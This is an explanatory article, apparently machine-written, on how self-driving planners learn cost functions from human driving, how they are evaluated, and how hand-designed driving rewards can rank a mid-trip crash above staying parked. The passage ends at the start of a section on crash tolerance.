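# Learned cost functions in self-driving planners and human judgements of driving

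## How a planner's cost function, its picture of the scene and human judgement fit together

A self-driving car's planner is the software that repeatedly chooses where the car will be during the next few seconds and how fast it will be moving. The planner uses a rule called a cost function to give a number to each of a set of candidate trajectories, which are paths together with their timing, and picks the trajectory with the lowest number. The same quantity with its sign reversed is called "reward" in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, and "utility" in utility theory. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) treats designing a reward and designing a cost as the same problem, so what goes wrong with one can go wrong with the other.

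Engineers used to write cost functions by hand, but increasingly they learn them from data, often from recordings of human driving. They hope that low-cost driving will then be driving that people find sensible, and much of the time it is. But a manoeuvre can have a low cost and still be unreasonable, meaning that human judges who know the real scene say a sensible driver would not make it. The planner, unlike the judges, has only its own picture of the scene to work with.

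### One planning cycle

The planner works from an estimate of the scene. The perception system turns raw readings from cameras, usually with radar and lidar (a laser range-finder), into a list of what is around the car. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner built at the company Motional and driven on the Las Vegas Strip. That planner receives every other road user as a type, a box with a direction, and a speed. It also receives the route to follow and a detailed map of lane centre lines, road edges, crossings, traffic lights and speed limits. Anything that does not fit these fields never reaches the planner, so a van with its hazard lights blinking and a van waiting in a queue are both represented as the same stationary box.

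The planner also needs a prediction of where other road users will be in a few seconds. Phan-Minh and colleagues use a simple car-following formula for cars and assume that pedestrians keep their current velocity. Other planners use several possible futures for each object, each with a probability.

The planner then generates candidate trajectories. Motional's generator applies a range of accelerations along the route, from hard braking at 5 m/s² to moderate speeding-up at 1.5 m/s², and typically produces 50 to 150 trajectories for the ego vehicle, the car being controlled. A safety filter removes those that could lead to a collision, given some assumptions about how other people will behave. A learned model scores the rest, and the best one goes to the controller that operates the steering, throttle and brakes. The car drives the first part of that trajectory, then the cycle repeats with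 new sensor readings. The cost function can only choose among trajectories the generator has proposed, so a failure can also originate in the generator.

For the scoring itself, the clearest worked-out example comes from Sadat, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Jointly Learnable Behavior and Trajectory Planning for Self-Driving Vehicles*, who were at Uber's self-driving group. Their cost is a weighted sum:

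cost(trajectory) = w₁ × c₁ + w₂ × c₂ + … + wₙ × cₙ

Each c is a sub-cost that measures one thing, and each w is the weight given to it. One sub-cost measures overlap with the predicted position of any object, averaged over that object's possible futures. Another grows with the square of any shortfall in safety distance, and grows faster at higher speeds. Other sub-costs penalise straying from the lane centre, following too closely, exceeding the speed limit, and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes). Distance travelled lowers a trajectory's total cost, because otherwise a car that never moved would have a fairly low cost.

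Small geometric choices inside a sub-cost can determine how the car behaves, and they are also decisions about manners. If the rule for following distance applied in full to every vehicle in the lane, a planner would queue behind a badly parked car for as long as it stood there. Sadat and colleagues avoid this by making a vehicle count less the further it sits to one side, which leaves room to edge past. For pedestrians, the planner instead places a stopping point on the road ahead of the person, and driving around them does not reduce the cost.

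### Hand-tuned costs, learned costs and joint learning

To tune a cost function by hand, engineers set its weights, watch how the car drives and then adjust them. Sadat and colleagues say that this takes up a very significant share of planning engineers' time, since a change elsewhere in the software can force them to retune. Phan-Minh and colleagues add that fixing the car's behaviour in one kind of situation often makes it worse in another.

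The alternative is to fit the cost function to demonstrations, which are recordings of human driving. Inverse reinforcement learning, for example, infers a cost function under which the demonstrated driving looks like a good choice. Systems differ in how much they learn. Sadat and colleagues keep sub-costs that people designed and learn only the weights, so an engineer can still look up the penalty for crossing a lane boundary. The Motional scoring model is a neural network with about 88,700 adjustable parameters, and its inputs include time to collision and the gap to the car ahead. In both cases, learning takes over the tedious part of the work, but people still decide what to measure and whose driving to copy. They still judge what good driving is, now mostly through their choice of data.

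A further step is to learn perception and planning together. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, explains the motive. When separate teams build separate modules, the perception module may be tuned to a detection score that is only weakly connected with planning. For example, the score may count a missed car on a side street the same as a missed van straight ahead. UniAD, a system from 2023, instead arranged detection, tracking, mapping and prediction around the final plan and trained them to support it. However, this makes a failure harder to trace to a component. Joint training can also produce shortcuts, where the system relies on its own current speed and largely ignores the cameras. Many recent systems therefore keep some readable intermediate stages, such as a list of objects or a set of candidate trajectories,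 which help an investigator examine whether the system's picture of the scene or its cost function was at fault.

### A parked van

Take a two-way street with a delivery van parked partly in the lane. The planner has three candidates. It can wait behind the van, pass close to it, or pass wide. The cost function is a toy one, with three terms:

cost = 1 × delay in seconds + W × metres over the centre line + 10 × metres of clearance short of 1 m

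W is the weight on lane-keeping. Passing close, for example, loses 1 second, crosses the line by half a metre and leaves half a metre too little clearance, so its total cost is 1 + 0.5W + 5.

| Manoeuvre | Delay | Over the line | Clearance | Cost at W = 4 | Cost at W = 11 | Cost at W = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 12 s | 0 m | no shortfall | 12 | **12** → not cheapest | **12** → cheapest |
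| Pass close | 1 s | 0.5 m | 0.5 m | 8 | 11.5 → cheapest | 16 |
| Pass wide | 2 s | 1 m | 1 m | 6 → cheapest | 13 | 22 |

With W at 4, the car swings out and passes the van with a metre to spare. An engineer who wants the car to cross the centre line less might raise W to 11. The car then stays closer to its own lane, but it passes the van with only half a metre to spare, next to a door that may open. With W at 20, the car waits instead of passing.

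The squeeze has the lowest total cost for every W between 8 and 12, and no number in that range looks reckless. Because the planner compares only totals, a heavier weight on lane-keeping, a reasonable aim, has reduced clearance. If the engineer had also doubled the clearance weight from 10 to 20, the squeeze would never win, and the car would pass wide for W below 10 and wait above it. So it makes little sense to ask whether 11 is a good weight for lane-keeping without knowing the other weights and the candidate manoeuvres. Knox and colleagues found a similar problem in a published reward function that penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving a lane further away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably.

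### Four kinds of human judgement

Whether squeezing past is unreasonable depends on who is asked and how. In this field, "human judgement" refers to at least four different things, and papers switch between them with little warning.

Planners learn from recordings of what drivers do mainly because those recordings exist in enormous quantities. But drivers often do things that no driving manual would recommend. According to *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain*, 43% of car drivers broke the limit on free-flowing 30 mph roads in 2024, so a planner that copied drivers faithfully would speed too.

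In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) had 15 students drive a simulator and later ride in it as passengers while the car drove in four styles, including a disguised version of their own. The students generally preferred a more defensive style than their own. They also tended to pick the style they believed was theirs, but they were often mistaken. Depending on the task, between 46% and 67% failed to recognise their own driving. With only 15 students and a projection screen, the study is weak evidence of how much caution passengers want. It is better evidence that the way a person drives can differ from the way they prefer to be driven, and that asking people how they drive does not resolve the difference.

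In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) had trained raters use a written scheme to grade three trajectories for each of a set of rare and difficult scenes from the robotaxi company Waymo. Each trajectory starts at 10 points. It loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency, and raters may deduct more when there are several faults. If a rater thinks half a metre from the van is unsafe, squeezing past gets 8, while waiting too long gets 9. The scheme is consistent and easy to audit, but it is also a hand-tuned cost function, in which somebody has decided that one safety fault weighs the same as two needless hesitations.

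A planner's driving can also be judged against the law, for example by an investigator after a crash. The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* lets a British driver cross even a solid centre line to pass a stationary vehicle, if that is necessary and the road is clear. Iowa's statute *Driving on right-hand side of roadway* similarly allows driving left of the centre around an obstruction, as long as the driver yields to oncoming vehicles close enough to be an immediate hazard. Both rules depend on oncoming traffic, but the toy cost function has no term for it. Its penalty per metre is the same whether the other lane is empty or has a bus in it.

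Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a general standard that self-driving cars must be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes this as an existing legal benchmark for human drivers. The government's draft safety principles, in the consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), place the standard above the average driver, an average that includes distracted and drunk drivers. Under these principles, any human driving data that a safety case relies on should represent unimpaired, attentive people who follow traffic rules. That would rule out much ordinary recorded driving as a benchmark.

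In the case of the van, a recording may show a driver squeezing through, but the same driver, as a passenger, may wish the car had stayed back. A rater may mark the car down for staying back, and the law may allow a wide pass if the road is clear. A study that reports agreement with human judgement has usually tested only one of these.

### Wrong cost, misread scene, wrong measure

When a car makes an unreasonable manoeuvre, or a planner with excellent scores drives badly, there are three places to look for the cause.

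The cost function may be wrong even when the planner estimates the scene accurately and adds up the terms correctly. In that case, the manoeuvre with the lowest total cost is one that people reject, as in the van example with W at 11.

The error may instead be in the planner's picture of the scene. With W back at 4, the car should pass wide. But if the scene estimate places the van half a metre nearer the kerb than it really is, the planner calculates that a close pass leaves a full metre of clearance. The close pass then costs 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 and the wide pass still costs 6, so the car passes close with half a metre of real clearance, as it did when the weight was wrong. A traffic cone recorded slightly out of place can also change the manoeuvre. Someone watching from the pavement could not tell whether the weight or the scene estimate was wrong, but someone who knew the van's true position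 could compare it with the estimated position, if the car's log had kept it.

The two causes are also linked, because a perception error in the training data can lead the planner to learn a wrong cost. Phan-Minh and colleagues trained on scenes labelled by an automatic perception system and treated those labels as the truth, which is reasonable for more than 500 hours of driving. But if such a system placed a van half a metre from its true position, the human driver would seem to have left half a metre more or less room than they did.

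The fault may instead lie in the measure, the test that people use to decide which planner is better. To see how this fault arises, one has to know the two ways of testing planners.

Open-loop evaluation compares a planned trajectory with a recording. The planner gets a recorded scene and proposes what to do, and nothing it proposes changes what happens next. The commonest score is displacement error. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) gives the formula for the average version, ADE:

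ADE = (1/T) × Σₜ ‖ŷₜ − yₜ‖

The metric is the average distance between the planned position ŷₜ and the human driver's recorded position yₜ over T time steps. Closed-loop evaluation lets the planner drive in a simulator, so each action changes the situation it faces next and small errors can grow.

Displacement error is easy to compute and repeatable, but it treats the recorded path as the only right answer. Suppose the human passed the van wide at a steady 5 m/s. A plan that squeezes past at the same speed is never more than half a metre off. A plan that stays behind the van is 20 m off after four seconds, and about 10 m off on average. By this measure, squeezing past is about twenty times better than waiting, even though waiting would at worst annoy people. Guan and colleagues similarly say that a logged trajectory is one driver's way through one situation, and that other good ways through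 it count as errors.

Evidence that this matters beyond toy examples comes from *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which gathered published results for seven planners that had both a displacement error and a driving score from a closed-loop simulator. UniAD had the lowest error, 0.73 m, but the second-lowest driving score, about 38. Hydra-NeXt had the best driving score, about 66, with an error of 0.92 m. The rank correlation between error and driving score was −0.36. A negative correlation is the hoped-for result, since less error should go with better driving, but this one is too weak to distinguish from chance. A modest real relationship would be hard to detect with only seven planners, so the result gives no reason to trust displacement error but does not quite show that it is useless.

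*ContinualDrive* (2026) tests this more directly by following the same planner through successive updates. In 12 runs, researchers retrained a learned planner in stages and compared the final version with the one they started from. The final version had a lower displacement error in 6 of the 12 runs, but it did worse on all four closed-loop measures in every run. In one case, the error over eight seconds fell by about 1.5 m while the main closed-loop score dropped from 0.528 to 0.454. Still, ranking the 12 runs by displacement error gave roughly the same order as ranking them by closed-loop driving. Displacement error seems to give some indication of which updates are worse than others, but it seems to be a poor guide to whether an update is an improvement, which is what a company wants to know before releasing it.

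Researchers have responded with better open-loop scores. The NAVSIM benchmark's EPDMS checks a plan against rules about collisions, road boundaries and progress, and Waymo's Rater Feedback Score compares it with trajectories that raters have graded. Neither score tests how the planner handles the situations its own plan leads to. *LaWanle* (2026) points out that in NAVSIM, a model never receives a camera view that its own plan produced.

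Closed-loop testing also distorts results. In the version that Phan-Minh and colleagues ran, the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements. If the planner waited behind the van where the human had driven on, a following car would hit it from behind, and the planner's safety score would fall because of a crash that a real driver would probably have avoided by braking. Simulators with reactive traffic fix that problem, but they also need a scoring rule. The rule behind the driving scores that Wang and colleagues compared with displacement error multiplies a planner's score by 0.7 each time it drives too slowly, so waiting behind vans can still lower the score substantially.

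## Experiments that learn costs from human driving

A recording of human driving shows which path the driver took, but not how much the driver minded a delay or a narrow gap. Inverse reinforcement learning infers those preferences by comparing the recorded path with other paths the car could have taken. Most of the experiments below use one of two methods to do this, and the parked van example is simple enough to show both.

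### Two ways to find the weights

Suppose a driver passed the van wide, and the toy planner still has the weights that made it squeeze past: 1 for delay, 11 for crossing the centre line and 10 for missing clearance. With these weights, squeezing past has a total cost of 11.5, waiting has 12 and the driver's wide pass has 13, so the weights need to change.

Maximum-margin learning requires the human path to cost less than every alternative, by a margin that grows with the difference between the two paths:

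cost(human path) ≤ cost(alternative) − margin(alternative)

Sadat and colleagues trained their cost function largely this way. Their margin is the distance between the two paths, plus fixed amounts if the alternative involves a different manoeuvre or a bad outcome. Training finds the alternatives that miss the requirement by the most and adjusts the weights against them. With a single worst alternative, the update is:

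gradient = sub-costs of the human path − sub-costs of the worst alternative

new weight = old weight × exp(−step size × gradient)

If the margin for the van is the average distance in metres, it is about 10 for waiting and 0.5 for squeezing past. Waiting should cost at least 23 but costs 12, a shortfall of 11, while squeezing past falls short by only 2. The first update therefore raises the cost of waiting relative to the human path, although the planner was about to squeeze past. The human path has 10 seconds less delay than waiting and crosses the line by a metre more, so with a step size of 0.05 the delay weight rises from 1 to 1.65 and the line weight falls from 11 to about 10.5. The clearance weight doesn't change. After one more update like this, squeezing past has the largest shortfall and the clearance weight starts to rise. After ten updates, the wide pass is the lowest-cost option,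 with delay, line and clearance weights of about 1.8, 8.1 and 12.2. Each update multiplies the old weight by a positive number, so no weight can turn negative and training can never reward a near miss.

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning allows for drivers who vary or make mistakes. It gives every candidate path a probability:

P(path) = exp(−cost of path) / Σ exp(−cost of each candidate)

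Each extra unit of cost makes a path about 2.7 times less likely. The name comes from the choice of the most spread-out probabilities that are consistent with the demonstrations, which avoids assuming more about the driver than the data support. Training looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable:

new weight = old weight + step size × (average sub-cost under the model − sub-cost of the human path)

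With the original weights, the model assigns a probability of 55% to squeezing past, 33% to waiting and 12% to the wide pass. The average delay under these probabilities is 4.8 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for the human. On average, the car crosses the line by 0.4 m and is 0.3 m short of clearance, while the human crossed the line by 1 m and was not short of clearance. A single update raises the weights on delay and clearance and lowers the weight on crossing the line.

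The driver's exact path is rarely among the planner's candidates, so researchers treat the nearest candidate as the driver's choice. Distance from the human path is therefore often used in training as well as in later evaluation.

### Cost maps for a golf cart

In an early large experiment, described in *Watch This*, Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner (2016) recorded 13 people driving a modified golf cart on footpaths and cycle lanes around Milton Keynes, England, over the course of a year. They cut more than 120 km of driving into over 25,000 samples, each about 15 m long, and kept 5% of them for testing.

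The cost function is a map that gives a cost to each 25 cm square of a grid. For each square, lidar readings provide the average height of the surface, how much the height varies and whether any scan reached the square. A neural network converts these into a cost. In each round of maximum-entropy training, a planner calculates how often a driver with those costs would visit each square. The update then lowers the cost of squares that people used more than the planner expected and raises the cost of those they used less.

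The researchers compared their learned cost maps with one they had carefully designed by hand and were using on their own vehicles. Paths from the best learned map were closer to human paths than those from the handmade map, with distance scores of 0.200 and 0.284. They also tested whether the maps could be used to separate paths that people had driven from artificial paths that ended in a collision. When the threshold was strict enough to reject every collision, the best learned map also rejected 21% of the drivable paths, while the handmade map rejected 44%. A second learned map rejected 47% and a third rejected all of them. The three learned maps differed only in the design of the network, so learning from people did not guarantee a usable map.

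The handmade map was also sensitive to lidar miscalibration, because it treated a large variation in height within a square as an obstacle. An error of as little as one degree in a lidar's angle can create phantom obstacles in front of the cart. On miscalibrated data, the handmade map rejected 97% of drivable paths. The learned map, whose training data had shown people driving straight through phantom obstacles, rejected 53%, which is poor but still left the cart some routes.

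The same group soon described a weakness of learning only from what people do, in *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning* (Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner, 2016). The corrections only reach squares that the human or the planner visits. Nobody drives down stairs, so the recordings contain very little about them. The learned maps even showed obstacles beginning about 13 m ahead of the cart, only because the demonstrations were 13 m long.

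Their remedy was to train the network first to reproduce the handmade map, which has a value for every square, and then to continue training it with human driving. The distance score was 0.286 for the handmade map, 0.218 for a network trained on demonstrations alone and 0.182 for the combination. The combined map also wrongly approved dangerous paths less often than the map from demonstrations alone. In the paper's examples, it learned that slopes are drivable and stairs are not, although the handmade map could get both wrong because a slope may exceed the height threshold and stairs may fit within it. All these maps describe static surroundings, so they leave out speed and moving pedestrians.

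### Learned costs in traffic

*End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2019) extended the cost map to moving traffic. Its network takes in lidar readings and a detailed map and produces a cost volume, a stack of cost maps with one for each moment of the next few seconds. A patch of road can have a high cost two seconds from now, when a cyclist will be crossing it, and a low cost two seconds later. The planner samples physically possible trajectories, adds up the cost of each position at the time the car would reach it, and picks the trajectory with the lowest total. Maximum-margin training lowers the cost of the path the human driver took and raises the cost of alternatives the planner might otherwise choose.

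The network also outputs the objects it detects and their predicted movements, so an engineer can examine its interpretation of the scene. But it gives the cost of a position as a single number, without separate values for comfort or clearance, so nobody can look up why the cost is high.

Human recordings also contain few collisions, so a planner can learn little about collisions from them. The margin can partly make up for this. *QuAD* (2024), a more recent planner that uses maximum-margin learning, has one margin for distance from the human path and a separate one for hitting a real object. A path that stays close to the human's but clips a parked car therefore counts as a serious mistake.

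Sadat and colleagues, from the same group as Zeng, used their readable sub-costs in two stages of planning. The first stage chooses a manoeuvre, such as changing lane, and a rough path. The second refines the path. If the stages have different cost functions, the second can undo the first's choices, so the researchers used the same function for both. They trained it on 12,000 scenes recorded by drivers who were told to drive smoothly and carefully.

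The simplest version had 30 weights. A second had separate weights for keeping lane, changing left and changing right, 90 in all. A third also had separate weights for each of 21 moments, 1,890 in all. Over three seconds, the distance from the human path was 1.99 m with 30 weights, 1.95 m with 90 and 1.50 m with 1,890. On another 5,500 difficult scenes, the share of plans that overlapped with another object within three seconds was 1.01% for the simplest version and 0.83% for the largest.

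Tuning 1,890 weights by hand would be virtually impossible, which is a good argument for learning them. But the experiment included no planner with hand-tuned weights. The main comparison was with a simpler planner that had also learned its weights, so the results mostly support using a richer, shared cost function. The largest version's path was the closest to the human drivers', but its sideways acceleration was about 66% higher than theirs, compared with 39% higher for the version with 90 weights.

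Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable Integrated Motion Prediction and Planning with Learnable Cost Function*, compared learned weights with hand-tuned ones. They learned seven of their planner's nine weights from Waymo's recordings. The average planning error was 1.58 m with the learned weights and 1.83 m with the hand-tuned ones. In a closed-loop test on 100 scenes, the planner collided or left its route in 5 with the learned weights and 13 with the hand-tuned ones. The difference is promising, but the number of scenes was small, and the other road users only replayed their recorded movements.

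The researchers fixed the other two weights, for running red lights and for getting too close to other road users, at 10. Most of the learned weights were lower than the hand-tuned ones, so the fixed safety weight counted for relatively more, which may explain part of the drop in failures. Because the safety weight was fixed, the experiment did not test whether people's driving can show how much safety should count.

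The companion study *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compared maximum entropy and maximum margin learning on 2,246 urban scenes. Both methods chose paths much closer to the human ones than a manually tuned cost did, and maximum entropy was only marginally better. The study also tested a neural network in place of the weighted sum of seven readable features. The human's choice ranked in the top three in 68.6% of scenes with the network and 69.9% with the weighted sum. On this evidence, learning the weights matters more than the choice of learning method. But the study was entirely open-loop, so it does not show how a car would drive using any of these cost functions.

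### Why learned weights do not reveal a driver's priorities

Huang and colleagues caution that learned weights may not reflect those in human driving. The sub-costs have different scales, since one is an angle and another a speed, and training adjusts the weights partly to balance those scales and make the optimisation easier. In the planner with nine weights, for example, following the direction of the lane had a learned weight of 3.23 and keeping to the speed limit had one of 0.055, but this does not show that drivers care about direction sixty times as much as speed. The researchers also consider the learned weights unsuitable for use in other planners.

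Even if every sub-cost had the same scale, many cost functions would fit the same demonstrations. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, calls inverse reinforcement learning ill-posed for this reason. In the van example, with weights of 1 for delay and 10 for clearance, the wide pass has the lowest cost for any line weight W below 8. A driver who hardly minds crossing the line (W = 1) and one who minds it a lot (W = 7) would therefore produce the same recording. Doubling all the weights would also leave the lowest-cost path unchanged.

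The difference matters only when the situation changes. Suppose the van's driver has returned and will pull away in four seconds. Waiting now costs 4. With W at 1, going around the van costs 3, so the car pulls out. With W at 7, going around costs 9, so the car waits. Both cost functions fit the original demonstration perfectly, but at most one of them predicts what the driver who gave it would do here.

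Each learning method has a way of choosing one cost function. Sadat and colleagues, for example, penalise large weights, which steers training towards small weights among the cost functions that satisfy the margins. This is a convention and adds no information about the driver, although more varied recordings do. If the same driver waited four seconds for a van to leave, that recording would rule out every W below 2.

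### When the cost function omits what the driver saw

Additional recordings help less if the cost function has no term for what the driver was reacting to. Suppose drivers go around the van when the road is clear and wait when a bus is coming. The toy cost function has no term for oncoming traffic, so the drivers seem to be choosing at random.

Suppose 60% of the drivers went around. If the delay weight stays at 1 and the clearance weight is high enough to make squeezing past rare, maximum-entropy learning gives a W of about 9.6. Going around then has a cost of 11.6 and waiting has a cost of 12, which produces the right proportions. This describes drivers in general accurately, but no value of W makes the planner do what they did, because it always takes the lowest-cost option. With a W of 9.6, it would pull out every time, whether or not a bus was coming, unless a separate collision check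 stopped it. If only 40% of drivers had gone around, the learned W would make it wait every time, even on an empty road.

Similar gaps occur in real systems. In the lidar grid from Milton Keynes, grass that drivers should keep off can look much like a path. Selecting scenes can also remove whole kinds of behaviour from the data. In their comparison of learning methods, Huang and colleagues left out scenes in which the car averaged less than 3 m/s, because they wanted to study choices such as changing lanes rather than waiting at red lights. That rule would also exclude most scenes in which a driver waited behind a van.

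A neural network with richer inputs can learn cues that nobody thought to specify, but only if the inputs contain them. Engineers can catch some omissions by running sanity checks on the cost function before any car drives with it.

### TreeIRL

*TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues at Motional, 2025) tested a learned cost over a much longer distance on public roads. Its planner is a successor to DriveIRL, the planner by Phan-Minh and colleagues. Most of DriveIRL's candidates accelerated or braked too much for the situation, and sometimes none was suitable.

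TreeIRL generates its candidate trajectories with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from the Go program AlphaGo. The search builds each trajectory by choosing one of five small changes in acceleration every half second for eight seconds, which makes about 150 billion possible sequences. It runs for only 400 rounds, concentrating on branches that have turned out well so far while still trying some less explored ones. It then passes 100 candidates to the scorer.

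A hand-written cost function determines which branches count as good, with weights of 10 for collisions and for lost clearance and 0.2 or less for everything else, including jerk and speed. The learned scorer then picks the most human-like candidate. Motional trained it on 1,360 hours of expert driving with a version of maximum-entropy learning. Engineers therefore still specify most of what counts as safe, while the scorer mainly affects how smoothly the car drives.

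When training the scorer, Tomov and colleagues also gave the early part of each recorded path more weight than the later part, because the later part may depend on events that could not have been predicted from the scene at the start. For example, a human driver's path over eight seconds may depend on a traffic light that turns green after five.

The researchers compared TreeIRL with tree search alone and with DriveIRL, both with and without its safety filter. All four planners had a collision rate of about 1% across 7,051 scenarios in a closed-loop simulator, so the researchers also looked at 134 difficult cases in which another car cut in at close range. They then road-tested all four in Las Vegas for a total of 536 miles, with a safety driver ready to take over. The takeover counts below are calculated from the mileages and rates in the paper.

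| Planner | Distance from human path in simulation | Collision rate in difficult cut-ins | Miles on the road | Safety takeovers | Miles per takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL | 3.53 m | 34% | 64 | 45 | 1.4 |
| DriveIRL with filter | 3.56 m | 16% | 88 | 13 | 6.8 |
| TreeIRL | 3.75 m | 19% | 268 | 15 | 17.9 |
| Tree search alone | 3.82 m | 31% | 116 | 15 | 7.7 |

TreeIRL had no clear lead in simulation, but on the road it went about 12.5 times as far between takeovers as DriveIRL. DriveIRL needed a takeover to prevent a collision with the car ahead every 2.6 miles, while TreeIRL needed none in 268 miles. The paper describes the improvement in safety as close to a hundredfold, which fits this kind of takeover but not safety takeovers as a whole.

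Adding the learned scorer to tree search raised the distance between takeovers from 7.7 to 17.9 miles and the distance between episodes of jerky driving from 2.8 to 13.4 miles. Each planner had only 15 takeovers, so the size of the safety gain is uncertain, but the scorer seems to have improved safety as well as comfort.

The filter made DriveIRL safer, but the test crew noted excessively slow driving once every 2.8 miles with it, compared with once every 5.9 miles without it and once every 134 miles for TreeIRL. The researchers suggest that by removing the apparently bad candidates, the filter left too little variety for the scorer to find a comfortable one.

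All of this concerns only speed. TreeIRL follows the centre of its lane, so it could stop smoothly behind the parked van but could not go around it.

### Does a path closer to the human's mean a better one?

Most of these experiments measure success at least partly by how close the planner's path is to the human driver's. A close match indicates that people would approve of the planner's driving only if the recorded driver drove well, small differences in position mean small differences in quality, and the people judging want the car to drive like the recorded driver. Studies of passengers suggest that the last condition does not always hold.

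The second assumption fails in one of Huang's tests. A network trained to imitate human driving and predict the motion of other road users came closest to the human path in open-loop evaluation, with an error of 2.90 m at five seconds, compared with 3.34 m for the planner with learned weights. In the closed-loop test, the network completed none of the 100 scenes. It collided in 42 and left its route in 58, because small errors took it into situations unlike any in its training data.

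TreeIRL's results are less extreme, but they come from real roads. DriveIRL was closest to the human path in simulation but needed the most takeovers per mile. The differences in distance were only about 30 cm, and four planners are too few to establish a pattern. In the difficult cut-ins, however, the filtered version of DriveIRL was by far the closest to the human path, at 3.30 m compared with 5.28 m for TreeIRL, and it also had the fewest collisions. Large differences in distance can be informative when the human did something important, such as braking for a car that cut in, but small differences in ordinary traffic seem to mean very little.

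Takeovers are closer to a human judgement of the manoeuvre. When Tomov and colleagues simulated the takeovers again without the intervention, a substantial number did not end in a collision. The safety driver had stepped in because the car's behaviour seemed unsafe. They argue that takeovers therefore better reflect what a passenger experiences. But a safety driver judges in an instant, and only interrupts behaviour that is alarming enough, so a car that held up the traffic behind it for a minute might never trigger a takeover.

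Some recent planners are still built on the assumption that people would approve of a path if it is close to an expert's. *Distill to Think, Foresee to Act* (2026) scores candidate paths for "physical safety" by their distance from the expert's path. It also scores how well they match the intentions generated by a vision-language model. The researchers have no precise human labels for this match, so they assume that the expert's path is a good one.

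### Learning from takeovers

Learned scorers remain common in 2026, though many now learn from more than recorded paths. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) lists distance from human driving as one possible measure alongside safety and traffic rules. *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a learned scorer to search for new trajectories instead of only ranking a fixed set. The scorer's accuracy matters more in such a search. *CLOVER* (2026), which trains its scorer on rule-based scores, warns that maximising an imperfect score can exploit the score's errors.

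Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, also used human driving, but they collected takeovers, in which drivers took control from a planner already in use. They gathered 11,162 of these from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. About a third of the raw recordings involved lane changes, and another 22% avoiding obstacles.

Drivers in these recordings may take over too late, and a planner that copies them learns to react late. They may also take over when the planner was doing nothing wrong. The researchers therefore created alternatives to each recorded path. Some start the driver's correction earlier, in steps of half a second. For example, if a driver swerved around a street cleaner at the last moment, one alternative makes the same swerve a second sooner. Others are variations on the planner's own plans, in case the correction was unnecessary or making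 it earlier would take the car off the road.

They then trained a scorer in two ways at once. In ordinary driving, it learns to prefer the candidate closest to the recorded path, much as in the earlier experiments. In the six seconds before a takeover, training gives that preference a tenth of its usual weight and also teaches the scorer to rate the recorded path lower relative to the alternatives. If a candidate then beats the recorded path by a set amount, it replaces that path as the planner's training example.

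In closed-loop tests on reconstructions of real scenes, the original planner succeeded 70.9% of the time. Imitating the takeover recordings raised this to 75.3%, and the new method raised it to 81.6%. The extra gain suggests that a takeover is more useful as a sign that something had already gone wrong than as a manoeuvre to copy. But a takeover does not show which part of the previous six seconds the driver objected to, or whether an earlier swerve would have satisfied them.

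## What analysis of the objective alone can reveal

The experiments above tested cost functions by using them to choose trajectories. Anyone who has the formula can find some faults sooner, just by calculating the costs of two drives. If people agree that one drive is better than the other, it should have the lower cost.

Knox and colleagues applied this idea to published research on reinforcement learning for driving. They reviewed 19 papers and closely examined the reward functions in 10 of them. Only one of the 10 described its reward and task completely, so Knox and colleagues asked the other nine papers' researchers for the missing details. Engineers had designed these rewards by hand, mostly for simulated cars, and none came from recordings of human driving.

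The review led to eight sanity checks. Four look for definite faults: a reward for a way of driving instead of its results, a ranking of drives that people would reject, a tolerance for too many crashes, and a loophole that a trained car has exploited. The other four look for warning signs. A reward may leave out something people care about, such as passengers' comfort, or count the same harm twice, such as when one penalty covers collisions and another covers repairs. Its designers may have published too little about it for anyone to check, or they may have tuned it by trial and error, as all eight teams that explained their methods had done. A reward tuned until one simulated car drives acceptably may suit only the learning algorithm and roads used in the tuning.

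### Crashing halfway or staying parked

Knox and colleagues checked how reward functions rank drives by comparing a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They assumed that nobody would prefer the crash. In one of the 10 tasks, a collision was impossible, which left nine reward functions to check. Seven of them give the crash a higher reward than staying parked.

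A reward function published with the driving simulator CARLA in 2017 gives 1 point per metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 points for a total wreck and up to 2 points for leaving the lane. On a 1 km trip, a car scores 0 if it stays parked, 501 if it crashes halfway and 1,003 if it arrives safely. Another reward function deducts 0.1 points every tenth of a second and 10 for a collision, so a car loses as many points by waiting ten seconds as by crashing. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) point out in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* that a car stuck behind an obstacle may then lose fewer points by driving into it than by waiting.

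A car trained on the CARLA reward would not aim to crash, since arriving safely earns twice as much as crashing. But staying parked is never the better choice under this reward, however likely a crash is.

The count of seven includes a reward for a racing video game, where crashing matters less. Knox and colleagues also had to assume trip lengths and speeds for several tasks, and they left out discounting, the usual practice of giving later rewards less weight. With a common discount of 1% per tenth of a second, a reward 30 seconds away gets about 5% of its full weight. Their totals therefore describe the objective as written, which may be rather different from what a car responds to in training.

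### How many kilometres per crash?

Two reward functions passed that test, but a reward can rank a crash below staying parked and still tolerate far too many crashes. The next check looks for the probability of success, p, at which driving and staying parked are worth the same:

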